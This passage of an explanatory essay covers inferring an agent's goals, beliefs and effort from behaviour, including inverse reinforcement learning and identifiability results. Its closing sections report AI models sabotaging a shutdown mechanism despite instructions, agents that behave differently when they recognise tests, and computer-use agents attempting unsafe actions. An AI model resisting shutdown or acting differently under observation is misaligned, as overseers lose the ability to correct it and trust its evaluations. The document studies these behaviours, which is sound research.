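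Real pedestrians also stop going to a café because they have grown tired of it. Preferences never change in the simulation, so a shift in habits is much better evidence of a false belief there than on a real street. The network also learned from examples labelled with the pedestrians' actual beliefs, which no real record of movement contains. Doering and colleagues accept that any finite record of behaviour fits many combinations of mental states, and they do not claim that behaviour alone can identify the right one.

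### Agents that plan badly

Most of the models so far treat an agent's mistakes as random, but people also make the same mistakes repeatedly, such as smoking every day while wishing to quit. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) use this example in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* to show how an observer could predict a person's behaviour well and still be wrong about what that person values.

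The model includes both false beliefs and inconsistency over time. A reward d steps away counts for 1 / (1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures impatience. If k is 1 per day, 100 dollars today is worth more than 110 tomorrow, which counts as 55. The order reverses a month ahead, when 110 dollars after 31 days is worth 3.44 and 100 dollars after 30 days is worth 3.23. Such a person will plan to wait for the larger sum, then take the smaller one when day 30 comes.

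The researchers distinguish agents that foresee this change in their preferences from those that do not. Alice does not foresee it, so she takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and gives in. Beth has similar tastes but foresees that she would give in, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The observer infers a joint posterior over the agent's tastes, beliefs, impatience, foresight and randomness.

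In a test with three trips, the agent ate at the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The model still gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, because the agent had gone out of its way to avoid temptation on the second trip, when it ate at the café. A model that assumed the agent was consistent inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café trip as noise. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54 per cent chose the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. That is too close to an even split to show that people generally agree with the first model's result, but it does show that many don't simply count visits.

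If the noodle shop on Beth's route is closed, she may instead have made the detour to eat there, not knowing it was closed. When the researchers didn't say what Beth knew or liked and asked people to explain her route, people cited false beliefs or ordinary preferences more often than avoiding temptation. Allowing for more kinds of error therefore gave three plausible explanations of the same walk, which differ in Beth's favourite restaurant or her reason for reaching it.

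Agents may also plan badly because thinking takes effort. The noise parameter β cannot represent this well, because it makes the chance of a mistake depend only on how much worse the mistake is. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, describe an agent that prefers an orange star to a blue one in a maze. It goes to the orange star when the route is easy to find, but settles for the blue star when finding the route takes more searching, even if the best route is no longer than before. A noisy but otherwise perfect planner would behave the same way in both mazes, so an observer who assumed the agent was such a planner might conclude that its preferences had changed.

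Their alternative gives each agent a budget, meaning the number of steps of computation it performs before it acts. The observer sums out the budget like any other hidden variable:

P(action | situation, reward) = the sum, over every budget b, of P(b) × P(action | situation, reward, b)

To infer how many steps an agent planned for, an observer has to work out what plan the agent would reach after each possible number of steps. Many planning methods improve a rough answer step by step and can stop at any time. Simulating 20 steps of such a method also produces the answers for 1 to 19 steps, so the observer needs only the longest simulation.

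Jacob and colleagues created five maze agents that looked between 1 and 20 moves ahead. The budget model predicted 44 per cent of their next moves correctly, compared with 20 per cent for a model with adjustable noise. It recovered the budgets almost perfectly, and the researchers attribute its remaining errors to wrong estimates of how much the agents valued each exit. Even with planning limits modelled correctly, the agents' preferences were harder to infer than their budgets. The comparison favoured the budget model because the agents planned in the way it assumed.

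The advantage nearly disappeared with people. In chess, the budget model predicted 44.2 per cent of moves and the best rival 43.8 per cent. In a game where one player describes a colour so that another can pick it out, the two approaches performed almost equally well. The inferred budgets were still informative, since they rose with a chess player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed for each move. But the researchers assumed that chess players want to win, so the chess results show that an observer can estimate effort when the goal is known. They do not show that an observer can separate effort from an unknown goal.

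### Can't or won't

An agent that fails to achieve something may not have been trying, or may not have been able to do it. Goal-directedness scores based on performance mix the two up, as MacDermott and colleagues acknowledged for theirs. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate them by comparing a model with what it could have done. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal:

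GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result within the model's abilities − random result)

A score of 1 means the model made full use of its abilities, and 0 means it did no better than chance. Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of four blocks. Picking blocks at random gives 15 centimetres on average, the model could average 16.8 given how accurately it measures, and it averages 16.2. Its score is (16.2 − 15) / (16.8 − 15), or 0.67. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it makes full use of the ability it has.

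The difficult part is finding out what a model can do. The researchers split each task into smaller ones and tested the model on each one. In the tower task, the model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had an error of about 10 per cent. They first asked each model to estimate one block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 towers, adding errors of that size to the true heights, to estimate how well the model would have done in the main task if it had measured as carefully as it did for the single block.

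In March and April 2025, researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on four tasks with three to five blocks. Most did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, with shortfalls too small to be certain of. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then continued without taking them.

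The scores differed from raw performance. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was the whole task. When it also had to choose the arrangement, it did no better than the other models, so it scored lower than weaker builders whose performance held up. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which is consistent with the score measuring a stable property of each model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

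A low score still has more than one explanation. The method assumes that the model can combine the smaller tasks, and that a short task calls for less motivation than a long one. It also measures only effort towards the goal in the instructions. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep answers short and finish quickly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. A model that stops early may therefore be pursuing a different goal rather than half-heartedly pursuing the stated one.

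All eight models are now well out of date, and the study left out reasoning models because they kept making up the environment's replies. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) has a newer design and takes a similar precaution, testing what a language-model agent can do in a grid world before changing the grid. The agent performed equally well after changes that left the task as hard as before, but harder tasks and irrelevant objects that looked like goals affected its performance. An observer who moved the agent to a harder grid without checking its abilities could mistake the drop in performance for a weaker commitment to its goal. The study also looks for beliefs in the agent's activations, the numbers computed inside its network.

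Lack of ability can also make a model look safer than it is. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tested AI agents that operate a computer on tasks where a sensible agent would hesitate because the request was unsafe or impossible. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3.2-11B, carried out the undesirable action in only 21 and 18 per cent of cases. But they set out to do it in 84 and 89 per cent, above the 81 per cent average for all the models. They mostly failed because they could not operate the computer well enough. The researchers could distinguish trying from succeeding because they had the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions.

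### The price of another variable

Each hidden variable gives the observer another way to explain behaviour that does not seem to fit a goal. Suppose a tenth of the robots that would otherwise head for the dock go to the charger instead, out of old habit. After three steps towards the charger, the probability that the robot wants the dock rises again, from 0.59 to 0.63. With enough such exceptions, a robot that wants the dock becomes as likely to head for the charger as one that wants to charge. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the probability returns to its prior of 0.8 and the observer has learned nothing about the goal.

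Leaving the variables out is no safer, since the answer of 0.24 was precise only because a real possibility had been left out. Records of many trips can help the observer decide whether to include belief. The model without belief gives three steps towards the charger a probability of 0.09 and three steps towards the dock 0.28. With belief, the probabilities are 0.17 and 0.20. If robots usually go to the dock, the simpler model will predict their trips better, and Bayes' rule will give it more weight than the more flexible one.

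But even if the flexible model performs better, the robots may not hold the beliefs it gives them. It implies that 44 per cent of robots head for the charger, 20 per cent because they want to charge and 24 per cent because they want the dock but think it is closed. A model in which 44 per cent of robots want to charge, and none has a false belief, predicts the same movements. Mathematicians have proved similar results about separating goals from planning errors. To choose between the two models, the observer needs evidence besides the robots' movements, such as a log of the closure notices they received.

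## What behaviour alone cannot settle

A longer log of trips would not help an observer choose between those two models. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the observations determine it uniquely, given stated assumptions. Researchers usually work out what is identifiable from behaviour by imagining an observer with unlimited data, who knows the agent's whole policy, including the exact probability of every action. If this observer still cannot determine something, watching for longer will not resolve it.

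### Different rewards, the same behaviour

Suppose the robot can drive from the junction straight to the dock, or stop at the charger on the way. It values a reward that comes one step later at 0.9 of the full amount. Here are two reward functions that it might have:

| Step | Reward function A | Reward function B |
|---|---|---|
| Junction to dock | 8 | 8 |
| Junction to charger | 0 | 9 |
| Charger to dock | 10 | 0 |

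The route through the charger is worth 9 under both A (0 + 0.9 × 10) and B (9 + 0.9 × 0). The direct route is worth 8 under both, so a perfectly rational robot goes through the charger either way. A noisily rational robot also behaves identically under A and B, because its choice depends only on the difference in value between the routes, which is 1. Yet under A the robot charges for the sake of a better delivery, while under B it wants to reach the charger and gains nothing from the delivery that follows.

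Researchers call the change from A to B potential shaping. Its general form is

new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next place) − Φ(current place)

where γ (gamma) is the discount factor, here 0.9, and Φ (phi) attaches a number to each place. In the example Φ is 10 at the charger and 0 elsewhere. The robot in effect receives a loan of 9 when it enters the charger and repays 10 when it leaves, which cancels out at its own rate of discount. Any other number would work as well as 10, so infinitely many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

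Adding a constant to every reward can also leave behaviour unchanged. If the robot goes on collecting rewards after it arrives, an extra 1 per step adds 10 to the value of both routes. But if the rewards stop at the dock, the number of steps matters. Subtracting 2 per step would then make the direct route better, at 6 against 5.2.

Chance creates another ambiguity. If a faulty lift takes the robot to the upper or lower floor with equal probability, an observer who sees the robot enter cannot tell which floor it prefers. The robot might get a reward of 10 for reaching the upper floor and 0 for the lower, or the reverse, or 5 for either. Its average reward is 5 in each case, so it has the same reason to enter the lift.

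In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved that, for a noisily rational agent with a known β, every reward function that fits the agent's policy differs from the true one only by potential shaping, by moving reward between the possible results of an action, or by both. A perfectly rational agent's behaviour reveals less. If the robot always goes through the charger, the direct route could be worth anything below 9. If it sometimes drives straight to the dock by mistake, the frequency of that mistake shows how much worse the direct route is.

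An observer who wants only the best route through the same warehouse can use any reward function that fits the robot's behaviour. The choice of function matters when the warehouse changes. If an engineer repairs the lift so that it always goes up, entering it becomes worth 10, 5 or 0, depending on which function was the true one. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the results of an action have changed, the old behaviour puts no limit on the average reward the agent would now get from that action. The proof requires rewards that can depend on where an action leads. If rewards depend only on the situation and the action, the ambiguity about the lift disappears, though potential shaping remains. Watching the robot in several different buildings can also remove much of the ambiguity.

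### Any goal fits, given the right planner

All this assumes that the observer knows how the robot turns its rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They describe an agent as a pair made up of a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill and biases. A pair is compatible with the agent if the planner turns the reward function into the policy the observer has seen.

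A planner could ignore its reward function and always produce the observed policy. Such a planner would fit the observed behaviour whatever its reward function was, so behaviour cannot rule out any reward function without some assumption about the planner.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair of planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Since running the planner on the reward function gives back the policy, no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. Some absurd pairs come very close to that minimum. One has a planner that ignores rewards, and a reward of zero for everything. Orseau and colleagues would call such a system a device. Another has a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and a reward of 1 for doing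 exactly what the policy does and 0 for anything else. Under this second pair, a robot that turns left at a junction does so because it wants to turn left there, and the same holds for its action everywhere else in the building.

Simplicity also cannot distinguish a competent agent from one that systematically acts against its own goals. In the noisily rational rule, reversing the signs of both β and the value leaves exp(β × value) unchanged, so the probability of every action stays the same. The robot may want to reach the dock and usually choose well, or it may want to stay as far from the dock as possible and usually choose the worst action available. The second description is almost as simple as the first, since its program needs only two extra minus signs.

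A sensible description of a person is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to include the person's biases, which are intricate. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner would need to record such details as errors, whereas the absurd pairs need only the policy, without identifying which parts of it are mistakes. If this is right, an observer who prefers simple explanations will favour the absurd ones.

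Armstrong and Mindermann present this last step as a conjecture. They support it by noting that people from different cultures disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple procedure for inferring someone's values from their behaviour. The earlier steps have a gap too, because a program's length depends on the language it is written in, and one could design a language in which the correct pair is a single character. The argument therefore applies to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. This requirement is modest, and a goal and its opposite still tie even if the conjecture is false.

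This problem is worse than the ambiguity between reward functions A and B, because watching the agent in more environments does not help. A robot that wants the opposite of what a competent robot wants, and always chooses the actions that serve its own goal worst, will behave like the competent robot in every building. An assistant that tried to serve the agent's wishes but knew only its policy could not rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

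Yet people often agree about one another's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, since the assumptions concern what counts as acting reasonably. Every method described so far relies on one. Requiring β to be positive, for example, excludes the backwards planner. Evans and colleagues' model of temptation goes further by specifying which mistakes an agent may make repeatedly.

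Evidence from outside the trajectory can support such assumptions. A company would soon get rid of a robot that reliably did the opposite of what its engineers intended, so a robot still in service probably does not choose actions that work against its goals. For people, one could argue that many biases were sensible responses to the conditions in which humans evolved, and use that to infer how humans plan. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this would be very hard in practice, and that it assumes human goals roughly amount to reproductive success, which they do not. Asking people how rational they are is not decisive either, because some change their minds about which answer is rational after hearing an argument, and the order of the questions can change what people say they value.

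An observer could also stop trying to identify the robot's true goal and only predict where it goes next. Any compatible pair would work for this, since all of them predict the same actions. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) makes the related point that many similar belief attributions may give identical predictions in the situations that matter, and that there may be no fact about which belief a system really has.

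Two descriptions of an agent's intent can fit everything it has done and still predict different behaviour once it can plan better. Suppose a robot regularly drives to its dock, and engineers install better route-planning software without changing its objective. If the robot wanted to reach the dock, it will now get there faster. If it wanted to avoid the dock, but its old planner chose the actions that served that goal worst, it will stop going. Anyone trying to help the robot would also need to know which description is right.

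### A planner that is slightly wrong

In practice, observers assume a model of how the agent plans and hope it is close enough. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines whether a mostly accurate model leads to a mostly accurate reward function, or whether a slight error in the model can make the inferred reward function badly wrong.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that an observer who uses the wrong value of β for a noisily rational agent will misjudge the size of the rewards but still rank every policy correctly. If the agent makes mistakes in some other pattern, an observer who assumes noisy rationality will still infer a reward function with the right best policies, as long as the agent tries every action sometimes and favours the best ones. Inference that assumes perfect behaviour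 is not robust to any error in that assumption.

No standard model is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of how actions affect the world. Even if the error is small, there is no guarantee that the inferred reward function will be similar to the true one, as Skalse and Abate showed after first presuming otherwise. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, if they rank all policies in the same order, to 1, if they rank them in opposite orders. Two unrelated functions are about 0.5 apart. If the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, the observer cannot be sure that the inferred reward function is less than 0.5 from the true one.

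The route through the charger shows why. The robot has reward function A and discounts by 0.9, but suppose the observer assumes 0.91. To match the robot's behaviour, the observer needs rewards that make the charger route worth 1 more than the direct route at the assumed discount. One solution is 8 for the direct route, −173 for driving to the charger and 200 for going on to the dock, because 0.91 × 200 − 173 = 9. With the assumed discount, these rewards fit everything the robot does. But at the robot's real discount factor, the charger route would be worth only 0.9 × 200 − 173 = 7, so a robot with these rewards would drive straight to the dock.

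No sensible observer would choose such a strange function, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis is worst-case, so one bad example is enough to break a guarantee. With an assumed discount factor of 0.901, the reward for the last step would have to exceed 1,000 to mislead the observer in this way. An observer with good reason to expect modest rewards could ignore that possibility, but the protection would then come from prior knowledge rather than from the robot's behaviour.

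Small errors in the record cause a similar difficulty. A robot that turns towards the dock 51 per cent of the time behaves almost the same as one that does so 49 per cent of the time, though they have opposite preferences. Skalse and Abate prove that requiring rewards of a certain size, in order to exclude such nearly indifferent agents, does not restore the guarantee.

These results give the most reason to doubt claims to have found what a person really wants. Economists' estimates of how fast people discount the future vary widely, and the hyperbolic discounting in Evans and colleagues' model does not correspond to any single discount factor. Skalse and Abate recommend using inverse reinforcement learning cautiously and examining the rewards it finds, perhaps alongside other kinds of data.

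### The same record, opposite decisions

An observer who knows an agent's goal, and knows that it plans perfectly, may still be unable to predict what it will do next, because its behaviour also depends on its world model, its internal representation of how its actions affect the world. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, imagines a delivery drone that sets a pizza down in traffic because its map marks a highway as the customer's address. Different world models can also produce the same observed behaviour.

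Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much this matters, using an AI that chooses between two medical treatments, numbered 0 and 1. The AI's goal is a good outcome for the patient, and it knows the patient's blood pressure, recorded as 0 or 1. The conditions favour the observer, because the AI always chooses what it believes is best, its beliefs about the effects of both treatments on its usual patients are exactly right, and the observer has unlimited data on those effects. Bellot and colleagues call an AI with such beliefs "grounded".

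The patients come in five equally common types, which neither the AI nor the observer can see. The table shows each type's outcome under treatment 0 and then under treatment 1, with 1 for good and 0 for bad. The last two columns show what two different world models, P and Q, imply if a second drug fixes everyone's blood pressure at 1.

| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Usual outcomes | Pressure fixed at 1, model P | Pressure fixed at 1, model Q |
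|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Among the usual patients, treatment 1 succeeds 60 per cent of the time and treatment 0 succeeds 40 per cent of the time, so the AI chooses treatment 1. Both world models, P and Q, predict these results, but their predictions differ once the second drug fixes the patients' blood pressure. Under P, treatment 1 then succeeds with probability 0.8 and treatment 0 with probability 0.2. Under Q, the probabilities are 0.4 for treatment 1 and 0.8 for treatment 0. An AI that had learned P would keep prescribing treatment 1, while one that had learned Q would switch to treatment 0.

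The disagreement comes entirely from types 2, 3 and 5. Types 1 and 4 already have a blood pressure of 1, so the second drug changes nothing for them. Nobody has observed the other three types at that level, so a world model can predict anything for them without contradicting the record.

This suggests a way to calculate what the observer can still rule out. Bellot and colleagues define the AI's preference gap as the success rate that it expects from one treatment minus the rate it expects from the other. To find the smallest possible gap in favour of treatment 1, the observer supposes that treatment 1 would fail for every patient never seen at a blood pressure of 1, and that treatment 0 would succeed for all of them:

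smallest gap = P(good outcome and pressure 1, under treatment 1) − P(good outcome and pressure 1, under treatment 0) − P(pressure 0)

This comes to 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.6, or −0.4. The same calculation for treatment 0 over treatment 1 gives 0.2 − 0.4 − 0.6, or −0.8. The gap in favour of treatment 1 is therefore between −0.4 and 0.8. Without any data it could have been anywhere between −1 and 1, so the observer has narrowed the range, but not enough to predict the choice.

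Bellot and colleagues call an AI weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. With two treatments, these are equivalent. Their first theorem covers cases where something fixes a variable at a known value, as the second drug does, and allows for further information about the patient. In these cases, the observer can rule out a decision if and only if the smallest gap in favour of some alternative is above zero. If the smallest gap is not above zero for any alternative, then for each alternative some world model fits all the data without favouring it, so no further analysis of the same data could rule the decision out.

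Behaviour is a good guide to new situations that resemble common old ones, and an observer can sometimes make a firm prediction about them. In the example, treatment 1 worked for every patient with a blood pressure of 1, and treatment 0 worked for half of them. If 90 per cent of the usual patients had been at that level, with the same success rates, the smallest gap would have been 0.9 − 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35, and the observer could have been certain that the AI would choose treatment 1. With these success rates, the prediction is safe whenever more than two thirds of the usual patients have a blood pressure of 1.

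Suppose the AI learns that something about blood pressure has changed, but the observer does not know what. Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer then cannot rule out any decision, whatever the record contains. The same is true if the AI has picked up an objective of its own with no known relation to the outcome the observer measures.

By one common definition, a decision is fair to a person if it would have led to an equally good result had that person belonged to a different group, such as another sex or race. Bellot and colleagues count an AI as intending to be fair if its own world model implies that its decisions are fair in this sense. They prove that any record of behaviour is consistent with this intention, so an observer can never conclude from behaviour that the AI intends to be unfair. An observer also can never conclude that the AI comes close to being fair. Behaviour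 does narrow down how much harm the AI believes its decisions cause, but only to a range.

### Recovering a world model from choices

Three of the same researchers also contributed to a study that seems to point the other way. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent competent at enough long tasks must have learned how its environment works, and that an observer can extract this knowledge from its policy without looking inside the agent or knowing how it was trained.

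The method gives the agent a choice between two goals that cannot both be achieved. Suppose the observer wants to know how often a sticky door opens when the robot pushes it. The robot must turn left or right before pushing the door ten times. It succeeds if it turns left and the door opens at most k times, or if it turns right and the door opens more than k times. If the door opens on 70 per cent of pushes, the best choice is to turn right for every k up to 6 and left from 7 onwards. The observer varies k, notes where the robot switches, and concludes that the door opens about 70 per cent of the time.

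More pushes make the estimate finer. If P is the true probability that an action has a given result, the error in the estimate is at most

√[2 × P × (1 − P) / ((n − 1) × (1 − δ))]

Here n is the greatest number of sub-goals in a row that the agent can handle. δ (delta) measures how far the agent falls short, so that its chance of achieving any such goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. For the door, the error is at most 0.22 for a perfect agent that can handle 10 sub-goals and at most 0.07 for one that can handle 100. It is at most 0.03 for an agent that can handle 1,000 but is only half as successful as the best possible one. So an agent cannot manage very long tasks even moderately well without accurate knowledge of its surroundings.

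If an agent cares only about the immediate result of its next action, its behaviour reveals nothing about the probabilities of different outcomes. Richens and colleagues construct an agent that is perfect at all such goals and behaves identically whatever those probabilities are. An agent may also lack knowledge of rare events, because it can do well at most tasks without that knowledge.

The researchers tested a simplified version of the method on agents in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and improved as the agents learned to handle longer tasks. This is encouraging, but such a small, fully observable environment is much simpler than a hospital.

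The two sets of results are compatible, mainly because they concern different knowledge. Richens and colleagues recover the probability of each result of the agent's actions in its usual environment. For the medical AI, these are the probabilities that each treatment leads to each combination of blood pressure and outcome. World models P and Q give the same probabilities, so recovering them perfectly would still leave the preference gap anywhere between −0.4 and 0.8. To predict what happens when somebody else sets the patient's blood pressure, the AI needs to know what causes what, and an agent can be perfect at every goal in its usual environment without knowing that. Richens and colleagues give an example in which two quantities change together at the same moment, and the agent can plan perfectly without knowing which causes the other. If prescribing the second drug were one of the AI's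 own actions, its effects would belong to the usual environment, and the method could recover them.

The two papers also start from different information. Richens and colleagues' observer sets the agent's goals and sees what it chooses for each of a long series of them. Bellot and colleagues' observer has a record of an agent pursuing one goal. An observer needs a model of the world to infer the goal by inverse reinforcement learning, and needs the goal to infer the model by Richens and colleagues' method. Someone watching a stranger who has promised nothing knows neither the goal nor the world model, and so cannot use either method as it stands.

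The theorem assumes that the agent is good at its tasks and recovers how the environment actually works. To recover the agent's beliefs, which may be false, Richens and colleagues instead assume that the agent does nearly as well as possible by the standards of its own world model. The same procedure then returns that model. If a robot wrongly thought the door was usually locked, the point at which it switched from right to left would reveal the mistake. The result shows that the agent's policy contains this information, but not that the agent consults such a model when it plans.

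How much an observer can recover of the beliefs and motives of agents built from language models is an open empirical question, according to *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025). An agent that helps another might be altruistic, expect a favour in return, or be forming an alliance. Giving such an agent a long series of test goals could help, if it treats them like any other goals. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that proofs of identifiability typically assume that the agent's policy does not depend on how the observer collects the data. An agent that recognises tests and acts differently during them breaks that assumption.

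## Testing rival explanations, and agents that know they are watched

An observer who can change an agent's situation can answer some questions that watching alone cannot. In Bergstra and Burgess's vending machine example, the thief learned more from seeing the machine refuse one disc of the right size but the wrong weight than from watching it accept any number of real coins. But the refusal did not show whether the machine responds to weight or to metal.

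The thief can make another disc to find out whether the machine checks size, weight or metal. Suppose the odds on the three were 3 to 1 to 1 at the start. After the refusal, weight and metal are at 46 per cent each and size is at 7 per cent. The next disc has the right weight but the wrong size and the wrong metal. If the machine accepts the disc, the probability of weight rises to 94 per cent. If it refuses, the probability of metal rises to 83 per cent.

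*Promise Theory* calls two patterns of promises equivalent under observation if an observer cannot distinguish between its assessments of the behaviour they produce. This equivalence depends on how the observer assesses the behaviour. Size and weight are equivalent for someone who has only real coins, but someone with the right disc can tell them apart.

The observer can run a similar test on the warehouse robot that heads for the charger, perhaps because it wrongly believes the dock is closed. After three steps towards the charger, the probability that it wanted the dock was 0.59, and more watching could hardly change it. The observer now sends the robot a notice that the dock is open. A robot that wants the dock should turn round, so three more steps towards the charger lower the probability to 0.10, while three steps towards the dock raise it to 0.95. The test works only if the robot receives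 the notice and believes it.

### Choosing a situation that separates the explanations

A good test is a situation in which the rival intents lead to different actions. The divergence introduced earlier, the average evidence per observation, measures how good a test is. In *Active Inference via Incentive Design* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2025), an observer adds payments to the agent's surroundings and chooses them to make this divergence as large as possible after allowing for their cost. The paper compares the observer to a teacher who designs an exam to distinguish students of different ability.

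For example, suppose two types of robot both prefer the dock to the charger, one by 4 units of reward and the other by 2. With β at 1, they choose the dock on 98 and 88 per cent of trips respectively. An observer watching a robot with the stronger preference would need about 63 trips on average to reach odds of 99 to 1. The most informative bonus for visiting the charger is one that leads one type to favour the charger while the other still favours the dock. A bonus of 3 units changes the percentages to 73 and 27, and the observer needs only about 10 trips. With a bonus of 10, both types nearly always go to the charger, and the observer needs more than 1,600 trips.

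Changing the routes can help too. Reward functions A and B produced identical behaviour in the warehouse, but under A the robot values the delivery that follows the charger, while under B it values the charger itself. Suppose the robot knows that an engineer has closed the road from the charger to the dock. Under A, the charger is now worth 0 and the direct route to the dock is worth 8, so the robot drives straight to the dock. Under B, the charger is still worth 9, so the robot goes there. More generally, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that if a noisily rational agent keeps the same reward function in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, its behaviour determines that function up to an added constant.

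How many environments would an observer need? Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answer this for an experimenter who can decide where every action leads. Their method has two stages:

1. The experimenter pairs up the locations and lets the agent either stay where it is or move to the other location in the pair. Its choice shows which of the two it values more. One experiment can test every pair, so each experiment halves the number of candidates for the most valued location. The same procedure finds the least valued one.
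2. At each remaining location, the agent chooses between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and worst locations. The experimenter adjusts the odds of the gamble until the agent is indifferent, which shows where that location lies between the two extremes.

With 16 locations, finding the best takes four experiments and finding the worst takes another four. Seven more experiments place every other location within an interval narrower than one hundredth of the full range. In general, the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the ratio of the number of locations to the permitted error.

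The theorem assumes that the agent always chooses optimally, that its rewards depend only on where it is, and that the experimenter sees its whole policy in each environment. The first assumption excludes the backwards planner, which no set of environments could expose. Two ambiguities remain. The experimenter cannot determine the units of reward or a constant added to it everywhere, but Amin and Singh regard this as harmless because neither ever affects behaviour. The experimenter also cannot rule out that the agent is indifferent to everything.

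Most experimenters have much less control. Amin and Singh also consider an experimenter who can only put up walls in a maze. An agent that always takes the shortest path to square x might care only about x, or might also like square y and pass through it when that adds no steps. A second maze shows that y is rewarding, and a third shows that the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4. When the experimenter has a fixed set of mazes, they propose choosing the one guaranteed to rule out the most remaining reward functions. This rule needs only slightly more mazes than the best possible strategy.

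Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend this approach to noisily rational agents observed through a limited number of demonstrations. Their observer first tries each available environment to get a rough estimate of the rewards, then repeatedly picks the environment expected to add the most information. In their experiments, this method learned equally useful rewards from as few as a fifth of the demonstrations that rival methods needed. But if part of the reward doesn't affect behaviour in any available environment, such as a robot's liking for a room it can never enter, the observer can't learn that part from any number of demonstrations.

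### Why language models resisted shutdown

A dispute over language models shows how designed tests work when nobody knows the agent's reward function. In July 2025, Palisade Research, a group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, published *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*. Its researchers gave models simple maths problems and, partway through, warned them that their computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down", three OpenAI models still sometimes resisted. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied, and three other models never resisted, with or without the instruction.

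A model might sabotage a shutdown because it wants to survive, or only because a shutdown would stop it from finishing the problems. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind suspected that the models did not know which of two conflicting instructions took priority. They built a similar environment and varied it to distinguish between these explanations. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 1,000 runs of each version.

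| Situation | A strong wish to survive predicts | A wish to follow the user's instructions predicts | Complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown notice during the task | Resistance | Uncertain | 7% |
| Same, with an advance instruction to allow shutdown | Resistance | Uncertain | 84% |
| Same, with shutdown given clear priority over the task | Resistance | Compliance | 100% |
| Same, and a newer model will replace this one | More resistance | Compliance | 100% |
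| Shutdown notice after the task, original instructions | Resistance | Compliance | 100% |

The last two rows are the most informative because a model that wants to survive should care a great deal about being wiped and replaced, and finishing its maths should not make it willing to shut down. The o3 and o4-mini models also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three versions. Gemini had no failures in 1,000 runs, so its true rate of non-compliance in that version is probably below 0.3 per cent.

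The 7 per cent figure is the share of runs in which Gemini immediately requested the next problem, which would trigger the shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything else as non-compliance, but the other 93 per cent of runs were not all sabotage, because Gemini often tried to submit its answers early or save its work. Palisade counted only successful sabotage.

The clarified instructions gave shutdown priority, but they also told the model to comply by continuing to request problems. Rajamanoharan and Nanda added the second point because Gemini sometimes did nothing, treating inaction as the way to accept a shutdown. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from explaining how to comply rather than from giving shutdown priority. The version with the notice after the task avoids this problem because it kept the original instructions.

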